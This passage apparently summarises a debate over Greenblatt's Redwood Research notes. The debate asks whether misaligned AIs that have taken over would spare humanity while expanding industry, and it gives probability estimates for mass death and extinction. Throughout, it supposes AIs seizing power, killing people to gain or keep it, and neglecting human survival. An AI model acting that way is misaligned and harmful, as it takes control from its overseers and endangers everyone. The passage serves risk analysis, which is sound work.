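An AI could also care a little about people without being willing to give up a small fraction of everything it has for them. In the discussion of the Redwood Research notes, the commenter who introduced the peaches and apples accused Greenblatt of confusing the two. If preserving Earth takes a billionth of the AI's resources, that could still be an entire galaxy of a hundred billion stars, and an AI that likes people could still prefer the galaxy.

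Another reader imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose it as much value as giving up eight million stars. The reader thought this AI would slow its growth to spare humanity, but it would accept a delay of only about twenty minutes. Ord puts the number of stars within reach at 10²¹ or more, so each second of delay loses at least 6,000 of them. To accept a month's delay, the AI would have to value every living person at more than two stars.

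Greenblatt replied that by "slight motivation" he had meant a willingness to allocate between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, which already takes the size of the universe into account. He would call the other attitude a "slight preference". He argued that some kinds of caring scale with wealth, even when the owner turns out to be enormously rich. He doubts that even people with fairly utilitarian views would kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy, so their concern for others can't be equivalent to a fixed number of stars.

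The commenter accepted that this describes people, and perhaps minds made of factions that bargain with each other, but thought it a poor description of an AI trained by reinforcement learning. The commenter added that indifference to scale might even make an AI worse at other tasks. Greenblatt answered that an advanced AI need not value resources linearly or care only about the final arrangement of matter.

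His reply clarifies what he meant, but it also makes the motive his argument requires less likely. Training might easily produce an AI that would prefer people to live if nothing else were at stake. An AI that would give up galaxies for them would need a stronger preference, and evidence for the first preference is only weak evidence for the second.

Satiation could close part of the gap. Suppose the reader's AI had the smoothly saturating curve instead, again with resources ten times its scale of appetite, and that its concern for people stayed the same fraction of its total value. It would then lose about 2,000 times less value from a given delay, so the concern that was enough for it to accept a delay of twenty minutes would be enough for about a month. Being nearly satisfied therefore makes an AI much safer to live under if it has a fixed, modest regard for people, but not if it is indifferent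 to them.

### A priority too small to act on

Even an AI that would gain more than it lost by sparing Earth might fail to do so. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never fulfil extremely small priorities well, even when these need few resources, if they are unrelated to their other activities. Organising the work takes more effort than it is worth, or nobody gets round to it. He considers it plausible but unlikely that a very capable AI would behave this way, and suggests that an AI in the middle of a huge industrial expansion may be better placed than people to pursue minor aims.

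The commenter who raised the galaxy objection described a related way an AI could fail to spare Earth. An AI that chooses somewhat randomly, but is more likely to choose options it prefers, might choose to preserve Earth if it only had to choose once. A real plan has many steps, though, and at each one the AI could switch to something it prefers. If it had a 99.9% chance of keeping to the plan at each step, it would complete a thousand steps only 37% of the time.

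Unlike most small chores, sparing Earth also has a deadline. If industry doubled every week, it would reach Earth's heat limit in less than seven weeks, so an AI that kept putting this off would soon have nothing left to preserve. But an AI running millions of copies of itself could easily delegate the task by assigning a few copies to work only on it from the start.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt gives rough probabilities for all this in the Redwood Research notes, which he describes as low-effort and very speculative. The probabilities are all conditional on misaligned AIs having already taken over.

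He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. That motivation might be their own concern for people, or it might come from a trade with aliens or other civilisations that care about human survival. He gives about a 20% chance that such a motivation would not be enough, because of impatience, an industrial race or neglect. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motivation exists and is enough.

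He then lowers the 20% to about 15%, because he sees perhaps a 30% chance of a large motivation (above one part in a thousand), which would usually overcome these obstacles. He also adjusts for the possibility that some AIs might not want to expand quickly. He ends with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it causes extinction.

It is easy to see how more impatience or racing would change this. On his adjusted figures, an adequate motive is missing in 28% of cases, since 1 − 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.28. Suppose the two death estimates rise in proportion to that number:

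| Chance that a small motive is not enough | No adequate motive | Most people die from industry | Extinction from industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (Greenblatt) | 28% | 25% | 15% |
| 30% | 41% | 36% | 22% |
| 50% | 58% | 52% | 31% |

If the chance that a small motive fails rises from 15% to 50%, both estimates roughly double. A greater chance of racing should raise them more than the same increase in impatience. A motive of one part in a thousand can outweigh a month's delay for a mildly impatient AI, but the same motive is far too small in a close race with weekly doubling. Large motives would then rescue fewer people, and Greenblatt would have less reason to lower his 20% to 15%.

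Disagreement about the 85% chance that AIs would have any reason to care moves the estimates more than the whole range of impatience and racing in the table. One reader who shared much of Greenblatt's reasoning put that chance at no more than 10–15%. Replacing 85% with 15%, and changing nothing else, raises the chance that industry kills most people to nearly 80% and the chance of extinction to 47%.

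Greenblatt later became less optimistic. In the Redwood Research discussion, he gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough by themselves to spend more than one part in ten billion of their resources on keeping people alive. Much of the original 85% must therefore depend on others giving the AIs something in return. He raised his estimate of the chance that rapid industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity, or do something comparably bad to them, to about 35%, and of the chance of an outcome close to extinction to about 25%. He attributed much of the change to uncertainty about which outcomes should count as extinction.

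In his original notes, Greenblatt put the total chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25% and expected about half of all people to die. Industrial growth accounts for only part of this danger. The rest comes from AIs killing people to gain or keep power and from AIs that are hostile to people. Greenblatt thinks a very small motivation to keep people alive would do little to prevent either, even if an AI gave up almost nothing by leaving Earth alone.
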